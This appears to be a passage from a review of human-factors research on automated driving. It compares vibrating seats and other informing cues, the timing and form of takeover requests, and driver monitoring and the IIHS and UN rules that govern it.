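Experiments tend to favour touch for simple signals. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite two meta-analyses. In one, adding touch to a display improved performance, most of all under heavy workload. In the other, touch worked better than sight for takeover requests during visually demanding tasks. Pandey describes a 2001 experiment by Van Erp and Van Veen in which drivers reacted faster, and with less mental effort, to directions from a vibrating seat than to those on a screen. But keeping track of several moving cars is harder than responding promptly to a single turn instruction or takeover request.

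### Information, warnings and requests

An informing cue gives the driver information about the road or traffic without calling for any action. It differs from a warning, which signals danger, and from a takeover request, but the same seat can deliver all three.

For years, GM has sold a seat that warns the driver by vibrating. According to Automotive Fleet's *Cadillac XTS Safety Seat Alerts Drivers to Dangers*, the seat pulses on the left or right when the car drifts out of its lane or gets close to an object while parking, and on both sides for a threat from the front or rear, but otherwise stays still. *Design and Development of a Tactile Takeover Warning System*, a 2025 study with 24 participants, describes a seat that issues takeover requests. The direction of the vibration shows the driver how to respond, and its urgency depends on the time to collision, which is the gap to the hazard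 divided by the closing speed.

These uses could easily conflict. A pulse on the left of the seat might mean "go left" if the seat is giving instructions, but "there is a car on the left" if it is giving information, in which case going left could cause a collision. Pandey proposes using touch alone for informing cues, since takeover requests are likely to combine vibration with sound or light. That should help if carmakers follow the convention. But a seat that vibrates for every passing car also gets the driver used to feeling a vibration and not acting on it.

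### A seat that shows the traffic behind

The best-known seat designed to keep drivers informed comes from GM's research centre in Israel. In *Situational Awareness For A Vehicle*, a patent application filed in 2014, Zelman and Tsimhoni (2016) criticised existing systems for warning drivers of hazards without keeping them up to date as conditions change. They proposed a seat that updates the driver more or less continuously through vibration, pressure or heat.

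Their main design divides the seat into six areas. The left, middle and right of the backrest correspond to the left, rear and right of the car, and the left, middle and right of the base correspond to the front left, front and front right. The output grows stronger or faster as conditions change. In their example, two cars are behind in the right-hand lane, so the driver feels the strongest output on the right of the backrest. This is an informing cue because it can signal an approaching car even when that car is in another lane and poses no immediate threat.

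*Using a Vibrotactile Seat for Facilitating the Handover of Control* (Telpaz, Rhindress and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of a simpler version with 26 people in a simulator. The research team included both inventors. While the car drove itself, motors in the seat back showed the position of vehicles approaching from behind. Then the car asked the driver to take over. With the vibrating seat, drivers reacted faster and more efficiently when they had to change lanes immediately after the handover. They also checked the mirrors more systematically in the first two seconds after the request.

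The team had already described such a seat in *Haptic seat for automated driving* (Telpaz, Rhindress and colleagues, 2015). Pandey's summary of that work gives much the same results: drivers responded faster and more efficiently, looked at the mirrors more just after the request, and were satisfied. The two publications are so alike that they may well describe the same experiment, so counting them as independent confirmation would be unwise.

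This is still the most encouraging result for the informing view, because it concerns what drivers did and not only what they said. But the test favoured the seat, because it signalled cars coming up from behind, which a driver who has to change lane at once needs to know about. The signal would have been less useful to a driver who only had to brake for a van. The mirror checks can also be explained in more than one way. Drivers may have known where the other cars were and looked to confirm it, or they may only have learned from the seat to check the mirrors. Either would be useful, but only the first means that they were aware of the traffic before the request came.

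Telpaz and colleagues also found, at least as importantly, that people with the vibrating seat looked at the road less often while the car was driving itself. Supporters can reasonably reply that a driver who can feel the traffic doesn't have to keep looking for it. But a look at the road takes in everything in view, while the seat covered only vehicles approaching from behind, so a driver who relied on it might know about the car on the left but not the van.

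Others have tried to convey the same information without vibration. *Dorsal haptic display* (2015) describes a backrest with a grid of 16 small motors that change its shape, so that drivers feel an obstacle behind them as a bulge. Most of the ten people in a pilot study could tell where the bulge was.

### Cues about what the car will do next

A driver who looks up from a phone also needs to know what the car is about to do. Sonoda and Wada (2017), in *Displaying System Situation Awareness Increases Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, put vibrating bands on drivers' wrists to indicate nearby traffic ahead and how the car would get past it. Drivers trusted the automation more when the cues gave the direction of the other vehicles than when they did not. This makes sense because a driver who feels a pulse on the correct side has some evidence that the car has detected the other vehicle.

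Whether it helps to increase drivers' trust depends on the level of automation. *Situational Awareness, Driver’s Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* presents trust as a benefit, on the grounds that drivers who know what is going on will trust the car and so do better at their secondary task. That is a fair aim at Level 3, but at Level 2 a cue that makes people more comfortable about looking away would make the out-of-the-loop problem worse.

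*Reading During Fully Automated Driving* (Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues, 2022) reports a study on real roads in which 18 people read while riding in a people carrier set up to seem fully automated. Either a visual display at the edge of their attention or a haptic one signalled the vehicle's coming movements. The displays significantly improved situation awareness but did not reduce mental workload. The team's earlier paper, *Gaining Situation Awareness through a Vibrotactile Display to Mitigate Motion Sickness* (2020), tested vibration as a way to reduce motion sickness, because passengers who can't see a bend coming are more likely to feel ill.

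The 2022 study shows that people can take in simple information about the car while they read, which supports the informing view. The visual display also helped, as Wickens's distinction between focal and ambient vision would suggest, so the study doesn't show that touch is the only way to inform them. Knowing that the car is about to turn is also much less than knowing what the traffic around it is doing.

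Gowda, Sibi and colleagues (2024), in *Nudge*, describe a less successful road test from 2015. They hid a human driver from view and sat 35 people, one at a time, in the passenger seat for a 15-minute trip through a residential area at about 25 mph. The passengers watched a short animated film and made hand gestures to show what they thought the car would do next. About three seconds before each event, an experimenter in the back set off one of three devices:

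- a backrest with vibration motors at 48 points
- a floorboard that tilted on air bags
- air bags that pushed the passenger's shoulders

Passengers responded fastest to the floorboard and slowest to the vibrating backrest. The shoulder bags produced the most accurate guesses but were uncomfortable and made some people angry. Vibration did poorly partly because how well people felt it depended on their build and clothing, and even a clear pattern seemed to take them longer to work out. Average trust in the car was 51.7 with the vibrating backrest and 55 in the control group that rode in the same car without a device, but with about seven people in each group, the difference means little.

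Gowda and colleagues chose places where they thought the view alone wouldn't reveal the car's path, and expected the control group, who had no cues, to react only after each event. Many of them reacted beforehand, as the people with cues did, because they picked up clues from the road and the car's motion. A fixed simulator lacks that motion, so it probably does overstate the benefit of such cues, at least when they signal the car's own movements. The car's motion can't reveal a vehicle approaching from behind, so this objection applies less to GM's seat.

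### Obstacles and worn lane markings

*Convey situation awareness in conditionally automated driving with a haptic seat* (2019), by Marine Capallera and colleagues in Switzerland, describes their first concept, a seat that signals obstacles around the car and the state of the lane markings. An automated car may depend on those markings to steer, so the driver would feel through the seat when worn markings might soon give the automation trouble.

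Capallera, Bresciani and colleagues developed the idea in two experiments, reported in French in *Comparaison de concepts d’interactions homme-véhicule pour soutenir le conducteur* (2022). They took inspiration from the GM seat and from work by Kunze and colleagues, who had combined seat vibration with lights to show how uncertain the automation was. Kunze's display had improved takeovers and reduced workload compared with a plain number on the dashboard.

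In the first experiment, 12 people felt vibrations in eight areas of the seat, six for obstacles and two for lane markings, and touched the matching area on a screen. They chose the correct area about 92% of the time. In most of their mistakes, they confused an obstacle signal with the lane-marking signal next to it, so the researchers made the obstacle vibrations continuous and the lane-marking vibrations intermittent.

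The second experiment put 28 people in a fixed simulator at Level 3. Their secondary task was a demanding memory exercise on a tablet, comparing each letter with the one shown two places earlier. They met worn lane markings, an obstacle in the opposite lane and finally obstacles blocking the road, which triggered a takeover request by sound and icon. One group felt a cue for each problem through the seat, another saw an icon on the tablet, and a control group got only the takeover request.

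After each problem, participants filled in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. They also wrote down what the problem had been.

| Group | Self-rated awareness (SART) | Named the type of problem correctly | Mental demand (20-point scale) | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating seat | 5.9 | 55% | 13.7 | 2.2 s |
| Icons on the tablet | 5.8 | 42% | 12.2 | 2.8 s |
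| No cues | 4.6 | 44% | 15.3 | 1.95 s |

None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nine or ten people per group. Taken at face value, the awareness scores favour the seat. The takeover times do not, since the people with no cues were the quickest, even though the other two groups had just been alerted to the obstacles.

The groups did differ significantly in the proportion of problems they reported, which averaged about 0.8 in the groups with cues and 0.35 in the control group. But participants could report a problem as soon as they felt a vibration or saw an icon, without having noticed anything on the road, so this result mainly shows that they perceived the cues.

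Capallera and colleagues suggest that people without cues may have been quicker because they looked at the road more. One of them admitted to sometimes giving up on the memory task to do so. The study had no eye tracking to check this explanation, but it fits the GM finding that drivers with the vibrating seat looked at the road less. In both cases the cue may partly replace the driver's own checks, so any estimate of its value has to subtract what those checks would have told the driver.

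### How many tests measured awareness

In *Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, Capallera, Angelini and colleagues found 37 articles, published between 2012 and April 2020, on displays meant to keep drivers aware at Level 3 and above. Of these, 30 included an experiment. Only 11 measured situation awareness directly. The rest inferred it from measures such as eye movements, reaction times or success at the secondary task, or did not assess it. Only two of the experiments took place in a real car.

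Only three articles used purely haptic displays, while twenty used purely visual ones. The three haptic displays were the GM seat, Sonoda and Wada's wristbands, and a wrist display from Yusof's team. The GM experiment measured eye movements and takeovers, Sonoda and Wada used their own questions, and Yusof's team used SART. None used SAGAT to check what drivers knew. When Capallera and colleagues extended the search to 2022, they found ten more articles, nine of which involved visual displays.

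The review still lists vibration on the wrist or in the seat among the methods that keep drivers aware, which is a generous reading of three small studies. Its more cautious conclusion, that the experiments differ too much to support specific recommendations, is easier to defend. The later Rice University experiment is much more directly relevant because it did use SAGAT questions, with drivers who were playing a phone game.

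Two studies from 2026 support the case but do not settle it. Wang and colleagues had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a drone as up to three other vehicles approached at once. In the car task, these could come from any of eight directions. Participants used screens, a vibrating vest with the screens off, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload no higher. Strikingly, the vest did well even by itself. But participants had no other task, so the experiment did not test whether the vest helps a busy driver. The awareness ratings again came from SART, which tracks people's confidence more closely than their knowledge, according to an earlier comparison that Wang and colleagues cite. With the screens off, clear pulses may therefore have made participants more confident without making them better informed.

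Zhu and colleagues did give drivers a secondary task. In a simulator, puffs of air signalled the car's next move, and surround sound signalled other road users: footsteps for a pedestrian, bells for a bicycle, an engine for a car. The puffs and sounds came faster as the risk of a collision rose. In the first study, with 21 people, the air and the sound each improved awareness, and the combination worked best. In the second, with 30 people, the combination helped more when the secondary task was hard than when it was easy. Drivers also reported less workload. The greater benefit during the hard task is close to what the informing view predicts, since the busiest drivers should benefit most from a channel that their task leaves free.

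Zhu and colleagues chose air over vibration because they doubted that vibration would work in a real car, where constant shaking from the engine and road might mask the signal. *Haptic Icons* (2025) partly addresses this concern. The study selected the most effective vibration patterns in an ordinary simulator, then tested them in a moving one that reproduced the noise and vibration of a real drive. It reported better awareness and smoother changes between driving modes than with conventional sounds, but relied on participants' own ratings.

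## The case for a well-designed request to take over

Other researchers see no need to keep a Level 3 driver informed for the whole trip. They think the driver can play the game undisturbed, as long as the car detects a problem early and issues a clear takeover request. Lu's doctoral thesis from Delft, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (2020), argues that continuous displays of what the automation can handle demand constant attention, and that drivers who are doing something else easily neglect them. *Unimodal and Multimodal Signals to Support Control Transitions in Semiautonomous Vehicles* (Salminen, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) raises the same objection to continuous information about the traffic.

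Whether this works depends on how long drivers need to catch up, and on whether the car can give them that long.

### What the driver has to do

Suppose the driver's car detects the van 240 metres ahead and issues a request at once. In the next eight seconds, the driver has to:

1. notice the signal
2. look up from the phone at the road
3. understand that the van has stopped and that the car on the left is gaining
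4. choose between braking and changing lane
5. get hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals
6. brake or steer

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence. The steps overlap, because drivers can reach for the wheel while they are still working out what is wrong. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which drivers took about the same time to do it in different situations. Most of the variation in takeover time therefore probably comes from the other steps, especially understanding the situation and choosing a response.

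Researchers usually measure takeover time from the start of the request to the driver's first deliberate action, defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can do either without understanding the situation, for example by braking reflexively when the alert sounds, and still have a short takeover time.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!”*, timed these steps in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h while 32 BMW employees did a visual search task on a screen. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and a tone and an icon told them to take over. Half of them had five seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had seven. (Researchers call this allowance the time budget.)

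Drivers with five seconds' notice began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average and to steer after 2.27. With seven seconds' notice, they began to brake after 3.10 seconds and to steer after 3.65. So they used at least half of the extra two seconds before acting and had the rest for the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less notice reacted faster but generally worse.

According to Lu's summary of the experiment, drivers looked away from the screen after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. By then, the average driver with five seconds' notice had already begun to brake or steer. Some of these drivers may have braked or steered before they knew what was around them.

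### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. Liang and colleagues report that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range probably reflects how much time drivers thought they had. In one experiment, people braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, people who received a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found a similar pattern in their review of 25 earlier studies. According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds' notice and 3.04 seconds when they had seven.

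Zhang and colleagues found longer takeover times when drivers were holding a device, when their other task was visual, and when they hadn't already been through a takeover in the same experiment. All three conditions would apply to the driver with the phone in a first real emergency. Age made no consistent difference.

Takeover times from real cars are often shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But manufacturers' trials usually involve test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone playing a game would take over.

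Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment, reported in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). Most earlier experiments had put drivers in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton instead tested routine requests, like those a driver would get before a motorway exit, during normal motorway driving in a simulator. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

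These drivers had no hazard to avoid, so the result doesn't show that some drivers need 25.7 seconds in an emergency. Someone who wants to finish a paragraph before taking the wheel is slow by choice. Zhang and colleagues also call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Still, the result is a good reason not to hurry drivers unnecessarily. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the researchers warn against using data from emergencies to decide how much notice drivers get in routine handovers.

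### Why the slowest drivers matter most

In the same article, Stanton argues that designers face the challenge of "accommodating the full range of response times", not just the average. Takeover times have a long tail, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but some people take many times longer than most. In the 14 studies that gave both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median, which is what a few very slow drivers would produce. Their analysis uses group averages, so it doesn't show how long these drivers took. In a presentation of the results, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

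The van example shows how much the tail matters. At 30 metres per second, the driver's car needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. That leaves the driver 184 metres, or about 6.1 seconds, to start braking.

Now suppose that takeover times average 3.66 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds, the figures Liang and colleagues give for young drivers on a phone call in dense simulated traffic. The average driver starts to brake almost two and a half seconds before the last possible moment. But if the times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits human response times, about 4% of drivers start too late to stop. Automatic emergency braking might save some of them, and others might swerve successfully, but a request that leaves one driver in 25 braking too late is still not good enough.

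Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were highly correlated, so conditions that make the average driver faster also tend to bring drivers' times closer together. A better request may therefore help the slowest drivers most.

### How long it takes to rebuild awareness

Drivers can take over before they know what is around them, so takeover time is a poor measure of how much notice they need. In a 2017 experiment, published as a chapter of Lu's thesis, Lu, Coster and de Winter tried to measure directly how long drivers take to become aware of the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car,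 faster or the same speed.

Participants judged the number of cars more accurately as clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and the cars' positions more accurately up to about 12 seconds, with little improvement beyond those lengths. But their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip tested. People apparently find the cars first and only then watch them long enough to see how they are moving. Participants also checked the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which fits this explanation.

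This is probably the source of the 20-second figure that Zhu and colleagues used in arguing for cues throughout the drive. The figure needs some care because the other cars' speeds differed from the participant's by at most 2.5 metres a second (9 km/h), which is hard to see in a small mirror on a computer screen. The car behind the driver with the phone is closing at six metres a second, so that driver should be able to tell much sooner that the car is gaining.

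In other respects, the experiment made the task easier than it would be in a real car. Participants weren't looking up from a game, they knew they would have to report what they saw, and no car changed lane or speed. They also didn't have to decide what to do. In a follow-up with 32 people, some clips ended with a car ahead slowing to a stop, and participants had to choose whether to brake, go left, go right or do nothing. After nine seconds of watching, they chose correctly only 75% of the time.

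At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 metres a second, so it must detect a problem that much further ahead for each extra second of notice it gives the driver.

| Notice | Distance covered at 120 km/h | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 167 m | Most drivers can act, but often hastily |
| 7 s | 233 m | Drivers know roughly how many cars are around them |
| 12 s | 400 m | Drivers know roughly where those cars are |
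| 20 s | 667 m | Drivers are still getting better at judging small differences in speed |
| 25.7 s | 857 m | The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment has taken over |

Earlier reviewers recommended figures near the top of this table. According to Zhang and colleagues, one review of 11 studies concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another, of 17 studies, that ten seconds seemed adequate. But both Gold and colleagues and Lu point out that the range of the car's sensors limits how much notice it can give. To give 20 seconds' notice of a stopped van, a car travelling at 120 km/h has to recognise the van from two-thirds of a kilometre away.

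Longer notice is much easier to provide when the car knows its route. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues compared 5 and 50 seconds' notice in a simulator, with 16 drivers and no emergency. They chose 50 seconds to represent the approach to a known motorway exit. After the longer notice, drivers controlled their speed better and showed more appropriate situation awareness. However, they could not take over early, so they had to use the whole 50 seconds. Drivers who can take over early may lose most of that benefit.

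A takeover request can also come too early. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better as notice increases beyond the time the driver needs, but get worse again if the notice is unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long each driver will take in each situation, then add a margin. That would suit a planned exit, where the car could allow more time for a driver absorbed in a game. It would help less with the van, because the car can't request a takeover before it detects the problem, although it could gain some time by slowing down as it makes the request.

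### Sight, sound, vibration or all three

Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times with requests by sound or vibration than with purely visual requests or none at all. That is what multiple resource theory predicts for a driver whose eyes are on a phone. A 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues tested every combination of the three senses. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times, in seconds:

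| Request | Driver on a phone call | Driver watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers responded faster to every combination of signals than to any single signal, but adding a signal for a third sense to the best pair made them no faster. The standard deviations were around one second, so response times varied far more between individual drivers than between types of request.

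Still, the choice of signal could matter. The fastest combination is about half a second faster than a purely visual request, and the driver's car travels about 15 metres in that time. If the average time in the earlier calculation fell by half a second and the spread shrank in proportion, the share of drivers who brake too late to stop for the van would fall from about 4% to about 1.5%.

Combined requests are probably fastest because drivers can respond to whichever signal they notice first. A driver on the phone may miss a beep, and one shifting position may miss the seat's vibration, but each may still notice the other signal. Combined requests also tend to be the most annoying, largely because drivers notice them whatever they are doing. The annoyance is acceptable in an emergency, but if the car makes many unnecessary requests, drivers may stop responding promptly or switch the system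 off.

A signal's design can matter as much as the sense it uses. Salminen and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took 6.9 seconds on average to notice a text request on a screen, and less than three seconds to notice requests by sound, touch or a combination. In their own experiment, with 12 people, the visual request was a row of flashing red lights reflected in the windscreen. Drivers playing a phone game responded to it in 1.99 seconds, compared with 2.08 for vibration and 2.26 for sound. No two signals differed by a statistically significant amount, but the lights clearly didn't have the disadvantage that the text had. Drivers can notice a flash with ambient vision, but reading text requires focal vision, which the phone occupies.

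Those drivers only had to grab the wheel and press a button, so their response times include little or no time spent understanding the traffic. The game also slowed them more than any choice of signal did. Without the game, they responded to the same three requests in 1.24 to 1.34 seconds.

### Requests that say what is wrong

A beep signals that the driver should take over but not why. A request could also identify the hazard or suggest what to do about it, which might help the driver understand the situation and choose a response faster.

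Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance*, had 30 students play Tetris on a phone until a broken-down vehicle blocked their lane seven seconds ahead. All of them heard beeps. Half also saw a general signal to take over, while the others saw red or green on each side to show whether that lane was safe to enter. The students who saw the lane colours took over in 2.46 seconds, compared with 2.75 for the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Their manoeuvres were significantly gentler.

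But drivers who received the extra information spent only 6.5% of the next seven seconds looking at the mirrors, compared with 12.4% for the others. They seem to have relied on the car's judgement instead of checking for themselves. That saves time when the car is right, but if it shows green for an occupied lane, these drivers are the most likely to steer into it.

Shi and colleagues also compared three places to show the information. Drivers took over about a quarter of a second sooner with strips of light at the edge of their view than with the instrument panel or a head-up display, which projects images onto the windscreen. They looked at the head-up display for longer than at the other two, and looked less at the broken-down vehicle behind it, even though designers often favour head-up displays because they let drivers keep their eyes up.

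Shi and colleagues based their traffic scenes on an earlier experiment in which Eriksson and others used augmented reality to draw information onto the driver's view of the road. In that experiment, 25 people played Angry Birds while the car drove. The seat vibrated to request a takeover when the car was 12 seconds from a much slower vehicle. A line of fast cars was coming up in the left lane. Sometimes it was so close that drivers had to brake and let it pass, and sometimes they had time to change lane ahead of it.

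| Added to the vibration | Chose correctly when they had to brake | Chose correctly when they could change lane | Braked when they could have changed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 96% | 12% |
| A blue sphere around the slow vehicle | 79% | 87% | 33% |
| A green left lane, or a red barrier along it | 85% | 100% | 3% |
| A green arrow to the left, or a red arrow backwards | 84% | 100% | 7% |

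None of the additions changed how quickly drivers first moved the wheel, but they affected what drivers decided. The sphere, which drew attention to the slow vehicle, did not help. Drivers could already see the vehicle, and a third of them then braked unnecessarily. The coloured lane helped because it showed whether there was room on the left. In Endsley's terms, drivers needed help with comprehension more than with perception.

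However, a car that can detect whether the left lane is free could perhaps change lane by itself. These requests are most useful when the car can still detect the traffic but can't continue for another reason, such as missing lane markings. They are least useful when the car can't continue because its sensors are working poorly, since the advice depends on the same sensors.

Vibration can also carry some of this information. In *Design and Development of a Tactile Takeover Warning System*, each pulse of the seat lasts 200 milliseconds, and the pulses come closer together as the time to collision falls:

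gap (in milliseconds) = 38.07 × time to collision (in seconds) + 1.41

At eight seconds from the van, the gap between pulses would be about 306 milliseconds, which gives roughly two pulses a second. At four seconds it would be 154 milliseconds, which gives nearly three pulses a second, and at two seconds it would be 78 milliseconds.

The 24 participants played Tetris until the request came. With eight seconds to collision, they took over in 2.04 seconds with the new seat and 3.12 seconds with one that gave three identical pulses all over. With four seconds to collision, the times were 1.75 and 2.05 seconds. A one-second gain is large by the standards of this research. But the location of the new seat's pulses also indicated whether to steer left, steer right or brake, so the experiment can't show whether the rhythm or the instruction helped. Drivers may have followed the instruction to steer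 left without first checking the left lane.

Extra information could in theory backfire if something interrupts the driver. In task-switching experiments, people who prepare for a specific task but then have to do another tend to suppress the first, which makes it harder to return to. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested whether this happens with takeover requests. In the laboratory, 45 people watched videos of a moving car. Some cues told them whether they would have to change lane or change speed, and others told them only that they would have to do one of the two. In half of the trials, they then had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before they could respond, which simulated a distraction such as a ringing phone.

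People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after the specific cue and 628 after the vague one. The interruption reduced the benefit of the specific cue from 50 to 37 milliseconds, but the feared reversal did not occur. A car at motorway speed travels only a metre or two in that time, and the measurements come from key presses by people who repeated the task many times. The experiment removes one objection to informative requests without showing that they would help much on the road.

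### Asking the driver to watch first

Splitting the request in two can also give drivers more time. The car first asks the driver to look at the road, and later asks for a takeover only if one is needed. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tried an early version with 32 drivers and another 16 for comparison. Lu reports that they thought it could improve safety, but they based this view on a comparison with their previous experiment.

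Lu then tested the idea with 41 drivers in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car asked the driver to monitor the road. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them. On other drives, the same drivers received only the takeover request. With both requests, they looked at the road when asked and performed better in the takeovers than with the takeover request alone. They also reported less workload and more trust.

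Part of this benefit must come from the extra seven seconds' notice, which a single early request to take over would also have provided. But a single request would have made drivers take over at every crossing, including the empty ones. A request to watch the road interrupts their game for only a few seconds, so the car can issue it before it is clear that the driver needs to take over. It also requires less attention than continuous informing cues do, since the driver can ignore the road until something is likely to happen.

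### Detecting the problem in time

All of these designs need a car that can detect, several seconds ahead, that the driver will have to take over. In the experiments, the researchers assumed that it could. Gold and colleagues even told participants that the system was flawless, to make them concentrate on the screen.

The assumption is reasonable for fixed features of the road. Lu proposes using detailed digital maps to time requests to monitor, and a map can show a crossing, a motorway exit or the end of the stretch where the automation works, but not a van that broke down a minute ago. The car's sensors don't always detect such a van early enough either. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the crash was hidden until the vehicle in front moved aside, so no choice of beep, light or vibration could have given the drivers more time. If the sensors miss the van, the car makes no request, and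 a driver who has learned to wait for one has no reason to look up.

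## The case for keeping the driver watching, and the case for not relying on the driver

Informing cues and takeover requests can't alert the driver to a hazard that the car hasn't detected. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think the driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road, because nobody else can spot what the car has missed. Others think people can't do this dependably, whatever the car does to keep them attentive, so the car has to be safe without their supervision.

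### Why a Level 2 driver has to look

If the sensors detect a car on the left but miss a van, a driver who relies on cues from the seat will know only about the car. Looking through the windscreen would probably reveal the van, because eyes and sensors tend to fail for different reasons.

Suppose, for illustration, that the car misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same vehicle only once in 100,000 times. An informing cue leaves the risk at one in 1,000 unless it gets the driver to look up. Real misses are partly related, since fog hampers both cameras and eyes, so an attentive driver reduces the risk by less than this, but still by a great deal.

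Supporters of this view therefore judge a cue by where it makes the driver look. GM's vibrating seat does badly by that standard, because drivers who had it looked at the road less. That may be acceptable at Level 3, where the car is responsible for noticing the van, but at Level 2 it removes the only check on the car's mistakes.

### How a car checks on its driver

Carmakers can also enforce attention through driver monitoring. The simplest systems measure the twisting force on the steering wheel, on the assumption that a resting hand will pull it slightly to one side. Other cars have touch sensors in the rim. A growing number have a camera facing the driver, usually infrared so that it works in the dark, and software that estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing.

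If the driver seems to have stopped paying attention, the car begins a series of warnings. A message on the dashboard might come first, then a sound or vibration, then a brief tap of the brakes. If none of this works, some cars slow down and stop, and some won't let the driver switch the automation back on.

The month-long Tesla study described earlier shows the problem with monitoring only the wheel. According to IIHS, Autopilot at that time relied entirely on a force sensor in the wheel. Electronics360, an engineering news site, reports that about half of the reminders came when the driver had one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers who were looking elsewhere could cancel a reminder without looking up. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that drivers took about three seconds on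 average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will just nudge the wheel.

Supporters of monitoring see this as an argument for cameras, since a driver can satisfy a gaze camera only by looking up. That seems plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the car monitored only the wheel. Drivers might learn to glance up briefly every few seconds, just as these drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

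### What testers and regulators ask for

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets out a timetable that starts when the driver's eyes leave the road or the driver's hands are no longer ready to steer:

- By 10 seconds, the car should be giving two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message.
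- By 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or begin to slow down.
- By 35 seconds, it should be slowing down whatever alerts it has given. It should also call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

The engineers tried to get around each car's driver monitoring by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, having the driver look down and, in cars that allow hands-free driving, giving the driver a phone-sized foam block to hold. IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* has separate tests for eye tracking and head tracking, which matters because a driver can glance down at a phone while facing forwards.

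Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None passed every monitoring test. BMW's system didn't react when the engineers covered the camera, and the Mercedes had no such camera. Seven systems still hadn't given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. The best-rated system, Lexus Teammate, gave sound and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. At least one system did well in every category, so the technology evidently existed and most carmakers had not used it. These ratings are more than two years old, and IIHS expected rapid improvement.

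European requirements are stricter about timing. UN Regulation 171, which has applied to Level 2 systems in Europe and many other countries since 2024, requires the car to check the driver's gaze as well as the hands. If the driver looks away for more than five seconds at normal speeds, the car must prompt them to look back. If they don't respond, it must give stronger warnings and eventually bring itself to a stop. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their European safety ratings, awards points to cars that detect a single look away of about three seconds, or shorter looks that add up to ten seconds within half a minute, including during manual driving.

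These delays matter at motorway speed. If the driver with the phone looks down just as the van comes into range, eight seconds away, an alert that meets the IIHS limit of 10 seconds could come two seconds after the crash. Under the UN rule, the request would come with three seconds and 90 metres left. The car needs 56 metres to stop, so the driver would have about 1.1 seconds to look up, understand and brake. With the Lexus alert, which comes after four seconds, the driver would have 2.1 seconds. Monitoring can stop a driver from watching a film for half an hour, but it offers much less protection against a single badly timed look at a phone.

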